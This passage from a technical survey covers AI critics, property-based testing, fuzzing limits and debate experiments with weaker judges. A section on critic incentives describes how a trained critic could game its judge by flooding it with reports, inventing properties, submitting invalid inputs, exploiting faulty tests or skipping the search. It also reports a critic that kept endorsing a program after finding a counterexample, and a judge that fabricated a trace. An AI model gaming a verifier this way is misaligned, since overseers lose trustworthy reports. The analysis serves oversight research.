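The most common kind was the weakest. Asking for simple postconditions made them more reliable but less useful. With only the description in the prompt, 77% of GPT-4's simple postconditions were correct, compared with 63% when it tried to describe the whole behaviour. But the correct simple ones detected 52% of all mutants, while the correct ones from the fuller attempts detected 85%.

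Those were short, self-contained Python problems. Zhang and Zhai (2026) used 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects in *POSTCONDBENCH*. They call a set of postconditions correct if none fails while the project's own tests run, and complete if the set also detects every mutant of the function. Each function has about 24 mutants on average.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, at least one of five | Complete, at least one of five |
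|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 82% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 9% | 40% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 6% | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 4% | 20% | 6% |

Claude's property sets were correct more often than GPT-5's but complete less often, so a judge who ranked critics by correctness alone would have picked the weaker tests. Completeness is a strict standard, since a set that misses one of 24 mutants fails. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier. Unfamiliar syntax was part of the problem, and a short guide to the specification languages raised Claude's share of correct sets to 81%, but its share of complete sets to only 28%.

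Zhang and Zhai also examined 50 mutants that postconditions from GPT-5 and Claude had missed, even though the postconditions were correct. In 78% of the cases, the conditions on the return value were too loose, often even when that value was a single number. In another 16%, the postconditions ignored part of an object's state, such as a field that the function should have set. A judge can therefore check, for each value that a function returns or changes, which assertion would fail if that value were wrong.

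Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, report much better results for tests in existing projects. They ran mutation tests on 40 projects that use Hypothesis and found that the average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. Tests that look for exceptions, check types or check that a collection contains something were over 19 times as effective as other kinds.

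That seems to contradict Endres and colleagues, who found that type checks were the weakest. The mutants may explain the difference. A wrong solution to a programming problem usually returns the right type, whereas a small random change to a working program can easily make it crash or return nothing. How useful a type check is therefore depends on the kind of fault one expects.

### What a mutation score leaves out

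An equivalent mutant changes the code without changing its behaviour, so no correct test can detect it. For example, `qsort` returns the same lists if its pivot is the last element instead of the first. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so somebody has to examine the mutants that the tests don't detect.

Deciding whether a mutant is equivalent to the original can take some care. Suppose a mutant of `qsort` changes `return []` in the first branch to `return xs`. The branch runs only when `xs` is empty, so the result always has the same value. But according to the example docstring, `qsort` returns a *new* list, and this mutant returns the caller's own empty list. If the caller later adds an element to the result, the input changes too. A judge who dismissed the mutant as equivalent would miss a requirement that neither assertion checks.

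Zhang and Zhai, like Endres and colleagues, avoided most of this work by keeping only mutants that fail an existing test suite. This removes equivalent mutants, but also real faults that the existing tests miss, the ones a new property would be most useful for finding.

Mutants also tend to be easy to trigger. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutants that property-based tests detected were caught within the first 20 inputs. A test with a high score may still miss a fault that only one input in 10,000 reveals. Deliberately inserted faults can also be easier to notice. Type checks in Endres and colleagues' study detected 27% of all mutants but only 14% of those from honest attempts. Scores are still useful for comparing tests, and Jing and colleagues cite earlier evidence that detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults. Scores are also fairly stable. When Zhang and Zhai removed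 a random fifth of the mutants, GPT-5's share of complete sets changed by less than one percentage point.

A stable score can still be measured against the wrong behaviour, because mutation testing starts from the program as it is written. A critic that took its property from the faulty `qsort` itself could write

```python
assert qsort(xs) == sorted(set(xs))
```

This test passes and detects every mutant that changes the output, so it gets a perfect score. One of those mutants changes `>` to `>=`, which fixes the fault, but the score counts it as a detected error.

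### How well people read properties

People seem to agree fairly well on whether an assertion follows from the documentation. Two raters in Vikram and colleagues' study labelled assertions from model-written tests with a kappa of 0.86, and judged 173 of 219 (79%) to be justified. The two reviewers of Agentic-PBT's bug reports had a kappa of 0.31, but the tasks and raters differed, so the comparison is loose. Vikram and colleagues did not ask their raters whether the assertions checked enough. Ravi and Coblenz measured what tests detect, not how well people understand them.

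Formal notation makes reading harder, and *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) describes reading and understanding formal specifications as a real challenge. Properties in ordinary Python avoid some of that difficulty, but Pierce notes that many programmers are not used to thinking about what a program should do in general. He also summarizes an observational study at the trading firm Jane Street, for which he credits Harrison Goldstein and Andrew Head. Developers there mostly used only a few kinds of property, such as comparisons with another implementation, invariants and round trips. A critic that keeps to these familiar forms will probably be easier to check.

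*Making Property-Based Testing Easier to Read for Humans* describes readSpec, a prototype that turns properties into nearly natural language for clients and users without technical training. In plain English, the order-only test would read "the output is in order", which sounds reasonable but is just as weak. *TerzoN* (2025) combines properties with individual examples in one interface and can warn the user when the two contradict each other. An example that `[0, 0]` should return `[0, 0]` would fail on the faulty function while the property passed, and the conflict would help the judge see what the property fails to check.

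Pierce thinks AI tools can help people write specifications but should not write them "all by themselves". A critic that proposes a property can make the judge's approval more meaningful by showing a few wrong outputs that the property rejects and any that it still accepts. A judge who can't follow the `Counter` assertion can still say whether `[0]` is the correct result of sorting `[0, 0]`.

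## Experiments with critics that must produce a failing input

In most of the cases so far, the judge was a person. Elasky and colleagues instead used a language model weaker than the one whose work it judged, and measured whether a critic helped the judge recognise wrong programs.

Earlier critics, such as CriticGPT, wrote only prose. OpenAI presented CriticGPT in 2024 to comment on model-written code. Early debates helped judges who couldn't see the evidence, such as a passage only the debaters could read. Elasky and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues found debate had weak effects or none when the judge could see everything, as a code reviewer can.

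### Debate on contest problems and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems with hidden tests and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model proposed a solution. In consultancy, it then defended the solution alone. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as the critic and first declared whether it agreed with the solution. After two rounds of speeches, a judge decided whether the solution was correct.

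The score is macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and on wrong solutions. A judge that always answers "correct" would be right 74% of the time on the first pairing below, but its macro-F1 would be about 42%.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Verdicts endorsing a wrong answer | Correct verdicts that the judge had verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
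| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

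The arrows run from consultancy to debate. In the three pairings that improved, the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected almost no additional correct ones. This is the more useful kind of improvement if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it.

Debate helped when two conditions held. First, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking for 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but for only 31% when there was a critic.

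Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The verification rates are approximate, because Claude Opus classified the judges' reasoning and no person checked its labels. A more obvious explanation, that criticism helps when the debater is better at checking solutions than at writing them, doesn't fit the results, because this was true of every debater, including the two whose criticism didn't help.

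Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where scores improved, judges who read only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the first pairing, the short version cost about 2 cents per problem and the full debate about 6 cents. When a second consultant replaced the critic and each consultant defended its own solution, the larger Qwen judge's score didn't change significantly and the smaller one's fell.

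The critic helped more when the judge did worse without it. Elasky and colleagues repeated the first pairing with a judge as strong as the critic, and the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Scores in debate hardly changed, but scores in consultancy rose. A critic is therefore most useful to a judge weaker than itself, which is the kind scalable oversight is concerned with, provided the judge can still check the criticism.

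### The judge's standard of proof

The prompt for the programming problems required the judge to have "a concrete failing input with a traced wrong output" before marking a solution incorrect. A structural argument that the code looked fragile was not enough. To mark a solution correct, the judge had to verify at least one non-trivial example.

The rule applied to the judge, so a critic could disagree without supplying an input and leave the judge to find one. The judge could not run anything. It received text and returned a verdict, so "traced" meant that it reasoned through the code step by step.

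Under these conditions, the rule sometimes led to invented evidence. In one problem, the program divided players into two teams and passed all ten hidden tests. The proposer and critic both called it correct, but the judge overruled them on the grounds that it would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python is the last element. The check `if prev_node != -1` on the line just above prevents this. The judge then traced one of the problem's examples twice and got two different outputs, 1121212 and 1111122. The program prints 1121122, which is correct.

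Elasky and colleagues found several such cases and tested a simpler prompt that omitted the rule and three related instructions, such as one to distrust the proposer's defence. For the first pairing, the debate score changed little, from 83.3% to 84.7%, while the consultancy score rose from 69.2% to 77.4%. This roughly halved debate's advantage over consultancy to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more robust estimate. For the gpt-oss judge, removing the instructions lowered the scores, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed.

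The experiment tested all four instructions together, so we can't isolate the effect of demanding a failing input. But these results show no sign that the demand helped a judge that couldn't run the input.

### Running an input and tracing it

One of the gpt-oss debates shows what the judge lost. The proposer's program was essentially this:

```python
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1
print(4 * m)
```

The critic named `n = 0` as a failing input and correctly gave the answer as 1, but it said the program would print 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1, and it endorsed the program with a stated confidence of 99%. The program has no such special case. On this input the loop never runs, `m` stays at 1, and the program prints 4. Running it would have shown within a second that the critic had found a real fault but predicted the wrong output.

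Critics make the same kind of mistake. On the programming problems, they rejected a correct solution in 3% to 11% of debates. For the two pairings whose critics were reviewed, the critic had traced the code wrongly in 65% to 85% of these cases. In one case, the critic left out a line that reduced a counter, concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated the trace after the proposer pointed out the missing line.

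Even a careful judge is unreliable on long traces. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. A judge that traces the code therefore depends on reduced inputs far more than one that runs it.

Tracing can also hide a fault because the reader follows the program the author meant to write. In another problem, the program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree of n vertices whose subtree sizes add up to s. If such a tree exists, the program prints the parent of each vertex from the second onwards; otherwise it prints "No". Elasky and colleagues describe one fault in the proposed solution, which rejects only sums below n even though the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when every other vertex is a child of the root.

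They present the debate as a success in which the critic argued from this lower bound and the judge confirmed it with its own input, n = 3 and s = 3. But the full transcript shows that the critic traced five inputs by hand, including one that exposes the fault, n = 2 and s = 2. The only tree with two vertices has a sum of 3, so the right answer is "No", but the critic expected "Yes" and recorded a pass. While preparing its first speech, it noticed the mistake and worked out the correct bound, but it still endorsed the program because it had been instructed not to change its position. In its next speech, the proposer dismissed "2 2" as an extreme case, so the critic's reasoning had apparently leaked into the debate, and the judge may have learned of the bound that way.

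Neither debater noticed the program's second fault, which is that it numbers vertices wrongly when it records them as parents for the next level. For n = 3 and s = 6, it prints the parents 1 and 3, which makes vertex 3 its own parent. The critic traced one of the examples, n = 6 and s = 15, and reported the output 1 1 2 3 4, but it used the correct vertex numbers instead of the program's and divided the children between the parents differently. The actual output is 1 1 3 3 5. This also happens to be a valid tree, so the example passes, and only a run on some other input reveals the fault.

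Running a program shows what it prints, but the judge must also know what it should have printed. For the tree problem, the judge can check a short property without a reference solution: if the program prints a tree, every vertex must descend from the root and the subtree sizes must add up to s. Checking this property on every valid pair of numbers up to n = 3 would expose both faults.

Elasky and colleagues did not test the difference directly by giving one judge the same critiques with and without the ability to run code. Their programs were also short enough to fit in a prompt, and the critics had no fuzzer, so we can't infer from the results how well a weak judge would do with a large codebase and a critic that can search it.

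### How often models find a failing input

In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues published REFUTE, a benchmark that gives a model credit only for a failing input. It contains 324 wrong solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. The model reads a problem and a wrong solution to it, then writes a script that must print, within one minute, an input on which the solution fails.

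The best model, o3-mini, found a failing input for about 9% of the wrong solutions. The researchers estimated from its contest rating that it could solve about 49% of the same problems, and they concluded that refuting a solution can be harder than writing one. The comparison is uneven because they chose wrong solutions that were unusually hard to break. They gave priority to those that had passed all the official tests before another contestant found an input that broke them. They also removed 58 that failed on random inputs from a generator written without seeing the code.

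The most informative part of the study for property-based testing is a variant in which each model had to write a random input generator and a slow but simple solution to serve as the oracle. A script then searched for inputs on which the simple solution and the wrong one disagreed.

| Model | Own solution as oracle | Official solution as oracle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0% | 9.9% |
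| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3.7% | 7.7% |

With its own oracle, o3-mini reached 8.3%. About 35% of all attempts with the models' own oracles ended in a false counterexample, and in 86% of those the supposedly simple solution was wrong. The generators were evidently better than the oracles. Having a model check its own expected outputs only partly fixes this. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that when models judged test cases they had written, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones.

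Letting a model run code before answering had mixed effects. DeepSeek-R1's invalid inputs fell from 45 to zero, and its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. The success rate of o3-mini fell from 8.6% to 6.8%.

These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Newer results on REFUTE are hard to find, and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) still quotes the original figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has since found more than 80% of the inserted faults in PBT-Bench, but PBT-Bench is a different task with a different kind of fault.

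Other experiments keep the basic design but change what counts as success. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) allows the model a single input for each faulty program. *CodeHacker* (2026) has an agent attack submissions that pass a benchmark's own tests but fail the contest's official ones. An attack succeeds only if the official solution accepts the input and the submission fails on it, so each success also exposes a gap in the benchmark's tests.

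### Training a critic to name one failing test

A model can also learn to find failing inputs from the results of running them. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method that trains a critic and a generator, the model that writes the solutions, against each other. (This generator is a language model, unlike the input generators of property-based testing.) For programming problems, a round goes like this:

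1. The generator writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The critic reads the problem and a solution and names one input on which it expects the solution to fail. It makes two such proposals for each solution.
3. A validator runs the input on a reference solution and on the generator's solution, and compares the outputs.
4. If the outputs differ, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator 0. If they agree, the generator gets 1 and the critic 0.
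5. Training makes each model more likely to produce the outputs that earned a 1 and less likely to produce those that earned a 0.

The critic is told to leave out the expected output, so it can't get that output wrong. Wrong expected outputs were the main cause of failed searches in REFUTE.

A single test can stand in for all of them because of how correctness works. Let $R(a,t)$ be 1 if solution $a$ passes test $t$ and 0 if it fails. The solution is correct if it passes every test, and since the values are only 0 and 1,

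$$\prod_t R(a,t) = \min_t R(a,t)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the worst test. Nobody can search all tests for the worst one, so the critic learns to guess it, and training becomes a game in which the generator tries to raise $R$ and the critic tries to lower it.

The table gives the average score over nine benchmark results for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The AceCoder-Rule method runs a fixed set of tests on every solution.

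| Training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCoder-Rule | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The difference in quality is small, but the critic's method ran only 192,000 tests during training, while the fixed set required 7.86 million. The critic's method also used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

The researchers also tried a critic that stayed fixed while the generator learned. At first, 42.3% of its tests exposed a real error. After three rounds the share had fallen to 33.9%, as the generator learned to avoid the faults this critic tested for. With a critic that kept training, the share stayed above 39%. It is less certain that this improved the finished generator, which solved 93.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, compared with 92.1% after training with the fixed critic. That is a difference of two problems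 out of 164.

The method depends on the reference solution. The training data didn't include any, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that did well on the existing tests, which GPT-4o had written. They reported 99.7% accuracy for these references. But the same Qwen model was one of the two generators they trained, and the validator can't detect a mistake that the reference and the generator both make.

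Even rare errors in the reference can become important as the generator improves. Suppose the reference is wrong on 3 problems in 1,000 and the critic finds every disagreement. When the generator is wrong on 400 problems, fewer than 1% of the critic's rewards come from errors in the reference. When the generator is wrong on only 10, the share rises to 3 out of 13, or 23%, and the critic is learning to find faults in the reference.

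In a separate experiment on biographies, the share of accurate facts in the generator's texts rose from 61.9% to 81.7% with a working validator. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, the share fell slightly, to 60.7%.

A real codebase seldom has a reference solution, so the validator would need another oracle, such as a sanitizer, an older version of the program or a property taken from the documentation. The first two can be applied without anyone's judgment, but they detect only crashes, memory errors and unintended changes. Someone has to decide whether a property is justified, which gives the critic an incentive to influence that decision.

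### What a critic gains by cheating

The debate experiments did not train the critics, and the prompt only described who would win and lose. Once training or payment depends on the judge's verdict, a critic can be rewarded for unwanted behaviour.

It can flood the judge with reports. Suppose that a critic earns $v$ for an accepted report, loses $c$ for a rejected one, and thinks that a report has probability $p$ of being accepted. Reporting pays if $pv > (1-p)c$, which means

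$$p > \frac{c}{v+c}$$

If there is no penalty for rejection, every report is worth sending, however doubtful. People who sent AI-written reports to curl while it still paid rewards were in roughly this position. If the penalty for a rejection equals the reward for an acceptance, the critic should report only when $p$ is above 50%, and if the penalty is four times the reward, only when $p$ is above 80%.

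A heavy penalty for false reports can stop a critic from reporting a real fault it isn't sure of. Requiring a failing input reduces this problem, because the critic can run the input first and be certain that the program behaves as reported. Its only remaining uncertainty is whether the input is valid and the property is justified. To avoid rewarding duplicates, the overseer can give one reward per repair and close every report whose input passes afterwards.

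A critic can also invent a property that the program was never meant to satisfy. The biography experiment in *RLAC* had the same weakness, because a critic rewarded for finding a false statement could make one up and attribute it to the text. *RLAC* therefore checked that the sentence the critic pointed to contained the statement before checking whether the statement was true. For software, the critic can quote the documentation, and a text search can confirm that the quotation exists. The judge must still decide whether the quotation implies the property. To discourage exaggeration, a stronger judge could review a random sample of accepted reports and penalize the critic for those it rejects.

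Invalid inputs give the critic a similar loophole. *RLAC* treats invalid proposals as failures of the critic, but the validator it describes for code only compares outputs. If the problem specifies positive numbers and the critic submits −1, two correct programs may well produce different outputs. Sinha and colleagues close this gap with a validator script that rejects such inputs first.

Sometimes the critic can win because the tests are wrong. Elasky and colleagues had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks. When they had models review it, the models flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included. For 1 to 10 January, the series should have ten days, but the test required nine. A critic that predicts failure would be correct even when the program does what the task asks. If the reward depends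 on the test result, the critic learns to look for bad tests. The researchers revised 768 tasks and excluded four before treating the collection as fit for debates.

Lazy search is harder to notice because a critic that didn't search gives the same answer as one that searched and found nothing. The shares below break down the critics' verdicts in the debate experiments.

| Critic | Task | Wrong answers endorsed | Correct answers rejected |
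|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 37% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% |

All five missed faults much more often than they invented them. This is partly lack of ability, but the instructions may have contributed. In the published code debate, the prompt tells the critic to agree if the solution is reasonable and warns that it will lose if it disagrees with a correct solution, though it also loses if it endorses a wrong one. The rule against changing position was worse, since it gave the critic in the tree problem a reason to suppress a counterexample it had already found. A critic should be able to withdraw an endorsement at any time without penalty.

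*RLAC* requires the critic to propose a test every time and rewards it only if the program fails that test, so the critic gains nothing by not searching. But when the program is correct, no valid test can produce a reward, and the critic can succeed only through an invalid input or an error in the reference. Even with faulty programs, a critic early in training gets almost no reward to learn from if it almost never finds a counterexample. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) identifies this as a main obstacle to training models to refute mathematical statements. Its remedy includes generating many false statements by altering existing theorems.

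Planted faults serve the same purpose for software and let an overseer reward diligence. Suppose one program in ten contains a planted fault and a proper search finds it half the time. A search then has a 5% chance of earning the reward, so the reward must outweigh the effort of 20 searches. The critic must not be able to tell planted faults from others, or it will search only for the planted ones.

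## Faults that the search does not reach

A critic can search diligently, test the right property and still miss a fault because none of its inputs makes the program fail. Even the corrected `qsort` fails on some lists that Hypothesis would practically never draw:

```python
qsort(list(range(2000)))     # RecursionError
```

The sorting function's logic is right, but by default Python stops a function that calls itself more than about 1,000 levels deep. In an ascending list, each pivot is the smallest remaining element, so each call removes only that element, and a list of 2,000 elements needs 2,000 levels. The docstring sets no limit on length, so this input is valid. A shuffled list of the same length usually needs only a few dozen levels, so the test would have to generate a list that is both very long and almost sorted to find the fault.

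### Checksums and rare values

Many file formats contain a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the data to reveal accidental damage. PNG images store a 32-bit checksum for each block. If a fuzzer changes the block, the stored checksum no longer matches, and a program that verifies the checksum may reject the file before running the code that interprets the image. A random replacement for the block matches the old checksum only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

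The usual remedy is to remove the check from the copy of the program that the fuzzer runs. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, from GitHub's Security Lab, recommends doing this before fuzzing starts. The original program would still reject a failing file found this way, so the critic has to correct the file's checksum and rerun it on the original. A generator can avoid the problem by drawing the data first and then computing the checksum from it. If the program requires a digital signature instead, the critic can't produce a valid one without the secret key.

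Comparison logging, which copies the values that a program compares into the input, gets past many simpler checks. But some faults involve no comparison. In GitHub's example, a web server computes in effect:

```c
size = content_length / (4312 - padding);
```

The client chooses `padding`, and the value 4312 makes the server divide by zero. A fuzzer executed this function 1,910 times without a failure. The first run covered the line, so coverage feedback did not steer the fuzzer toward other values. If `padding` were a random 16-bit number, 1,910 runs would have about a 3% chance of finding the fault.

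libFuzzer can record the values used in divisions, which would help here, but the user can't restrict this to particular variables. The researcher at GitHub therefore wrote a tool that divides the possible values of a chosen variable into ranges and treats each range as new code. This rewards the fuzzer for trying unusual values. However, somebody has to choose the variables, and hitting one value in a range of 1,000 still takes about 1,000 tries.

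Symbolic execution follows a path through the program with unknowns in place of the input bytes. It collects the conditions the bytes must satisfy and passes them to a solver, which computes concrete values. The web server's equation, 4312 − padding = 0, is easy to solve, but those for a cryptographic hash are practically unsolvable. The number of paths is another limit, since 20 independent branches give about a million.

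A critic that reads the code has an easier option, because it can notice the subtraction and try 4312.

### Long runs and thread timing

Some faults need more data or time than a fuzzer allows. According to GitHub, AFL limits inputs to 1 MB, and fuzzers typically stop each run after 1 to 10 milliseconds. One fault in the XML library libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 GB. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, appears only after a 32-bit counter wraps around, and demonstrating it took 12 hours. GitHub's researcher knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for such cases and uses other methods, including manual code review.

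A fault that needs a large input is easier to reach when a short test case can generate that input. Mozilla describes a Firefox fault that needs an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that fits in 16 bits. Fuzzers missed it for years, but the AI-written test case is extremely small, presumably because a few lines of script can add the rows. For a counter that takes hours to overflow, a critic could build a copy of the program with an 8-bit counter, which overflows after 256 steps. If the copy failed, the critic would still have to show that the original counter can reach its own limit.

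Fuzzing can also miss faults that appear only after a long sequence of calls, because a random sequence may never put the program in the state where the fault can occur. Snapshot fuzzing saves the program's state at a chosen point and restores it before each test, so the fuzzer doesn't have to repeat the steps that led there. This helps only if the chosen point is close to the fault.

Edge coverage also ignores the order in which code runs. Suppose two plugins read and change the same variables. Running them in the opposite order can leave the program in a different state while executing the same edges, in which case the fuzzer discards the new input. AFL++ can instead record each edge together with the functions active at the time, or with the last few locations executed. This distinguishes more states, but gives the fuzzer far more combinations to explore.

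When a program has several threads, the same input can pass on one run and fail on the next. Suppose two threads each read a counter, add 1 and write the result back. If both read before either writes, the program loses one increment. Four of the six possible orders of these reads and writes lose an increment, but usually one thread finishes before the other starts, so the test nearly always passes.

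Schedule control lets the testing tool decide which thread runs next. The tool can try unusual orders and replay one that fails, but it can't try every order unless the program is very small. Two threads with 10 steps each can run in 184,756 orders, and with 20 steps each they can run in about 138 billion. A test can also make a bad order more likely. One of Mozilla's published test cases makes a copying loop run so long that another operation has time to interfere.

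### Code and conditions outside the test

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub reported 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for seven years. GStreamer had only two harnesses, which executed about 19% of its code, compared with OSS-Fuzz's 93% coverage of the compression library bzip2. Agents can write more harnesses, but even FuzzAgent left almost three quarters of the branches in the 20 libraries it fuzzed unexecuted.

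The choice of targets can also leave gaps. Researchers kept finding vulnerabilities in Exiv2, a library for image metadata, after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for more than three years. GitHub attributes this to people testing the code that reads media files more than the code that writes them. File converters and thumbnail generators also run the writing code, often in the background.

Poppler had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage, but its fuzzing build left out software that users had installed. Ubuntu's document viewer Evince uses Poppler for PDF files and comes with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. The OSS-Fuzz build didn't include DjVuLibre, where a researcher found a critical vulnerability. Several of Poppler's other libraries were apparently built without instrumentation, so the fuzzer received no feedback from them. A critic can find such gaps by comparing the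 libraries in the tested build with those in the released package.

Sometimes the build fails and the fuzzer tests nothing. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds in which 91,240, or about 9%, failed. GitHub warns that developers may think their project is protected once they enroll it, even if it never builds.

Other code runs only when something goes wrong, such as a failed memory allocation or an interrupted connection. Fault injection causes these conditions deliberately. The test case for one Firefox fault imitates a malicious DNS server by intercepting the function calls that look up addresses. The test case for another modifies the colour picker to simulate a choice that normally only a user can make. The critic then has to show that the simulated condition can occur outside the test.

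### Two faults in heavily fuzzed code

In September 2023, Google fixed a memory error that attackers had already exploited in libwebp, the library Chrome uses for WebP images. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* notes that OSS-Fuzz had extensively covered the part of the library that contained the fault. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, by the lead developer of AFL++, adds that two of libwebp's seven fuzzing harnesses crash when given a known bad file, so those harnesses could reach the fault and AddressSanitizer could detect it.

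The fuzzer never produced an image that triggers the fault. Such an image must contain four valid tables of the maximum size, followed by a particular kind of invalid one. If any part is wrong, the decoder rejects the image safely, and the fuzzer gets no feedback that the file was close. In the earlier parser that expects the letters SORT, each correct letter leads to a new edge. For libwebp, SRLabs estimates that the fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes without such feedback. If only one combination worked, that would take $256^{20}$, or about $10^{48}$, tries on average.

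To test this, SRLabs ran AFL++ in many configurations, including comparison logging and context-sensitive coverage. It instrumented only functions on the path to the fault, to focus the search. AFL++ produced no crash in three days. When a seed file contained two thirds of the necessary tables, AFL++ still needed about 40 hours to trigger the crash. An earlier version of the article had reported success, but a partly corrupted file had accidentally got into the seeds.

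It is unclear whether symbolic execution could have found the fault. Isosceles says newer tools might be able to, while SRLabs thinks they can't but didn't test one in its experiment. Isosceles suspects that somebody found the fault by reading the code.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that a model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg's H.264 decoder numbers the slices in each frame and uses 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. A real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number, and random changes to real videos are very unlikely to produce one that does. The mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 code change turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had executed the faulty line five million times.

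Claude Mythos Preview typically reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a fault and runs the program to check it. It can therefore construct an unusual input deliberately, and AddressSanitizer can confirm the failure. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also revealed other vulnerabilities. Anthropic sells the model, and the account omits how many faults the model missed, so it can't show what share of the faults missed by fuzzers such a critic would find. Both this fault and the one in Firefox's tables depend on a 16-bit limit, which suggests that a critic should check whether a valid input can exceed each counter's limit.

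### What a run without failures is worth

Suppose that a test has passed on $n$ independent inputs. If a share $p$ of the inputs that it draws would fail, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of $1-p$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

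| Inputs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 5,000,000 | 0.00006% |

If the true rate were above 1.5%, a run of 200 inputs would have revealed a failure more than 95% of the time.

The bound applies only to the distribution the test draws from. The faulty `qsort` passes on 200 short lists without repeated elements but fails on about 70% of lists of five random digits. The five million executions of FFmpeg's faulty line give a tiny bound for the videos that fuzzers generated, but that bound doesn't cover a video that an attacker builds by hand.

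A coverage-guided fuzzer also violates the assumption of independence, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, approaches the problem by estimating how likely the next input is to show something new. He borrows the method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to find from the ones they have rarely seen. In testing, a species can be a path through the program. If $f_1$ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, the estimate is

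$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reason is that exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ inputs took a path that none of the others took, so each of these would have taken a new path if it had come last. If 10,000 inputs include 20 of these, the next input has about a 0.2% chance of taking a new path. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the formula to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it in breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

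Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, use the chance that the next input shows something new as an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a fault. This is valid if an unseen fault itself counts as something new. But an estimate based only on coverage can be too low when the failing input executes no new code. Suppose that `qsort` is tested on random lists of five integers between 0 and 9,999 and fails on the 0.1% that contain a repeat. After 200 lists, the test has probably found no failure and has executed every edge many times. No edge has occurred only once, so the estimate is zero, below the true failure rate of 0.1%. The $3/n$ bound of 1.5% is still correct.

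The estimate can also be far too high, because one input may execute many new blocks of code. In Lee and Böhme's example, four blocks have occurred exactly once after 99 inputs, which gives an estimate of 0.04. The next input enters a rarely used part of the program and raises the number of such blocks to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain a block that occurred once. Only three of the 100 inputs do, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the older method's.

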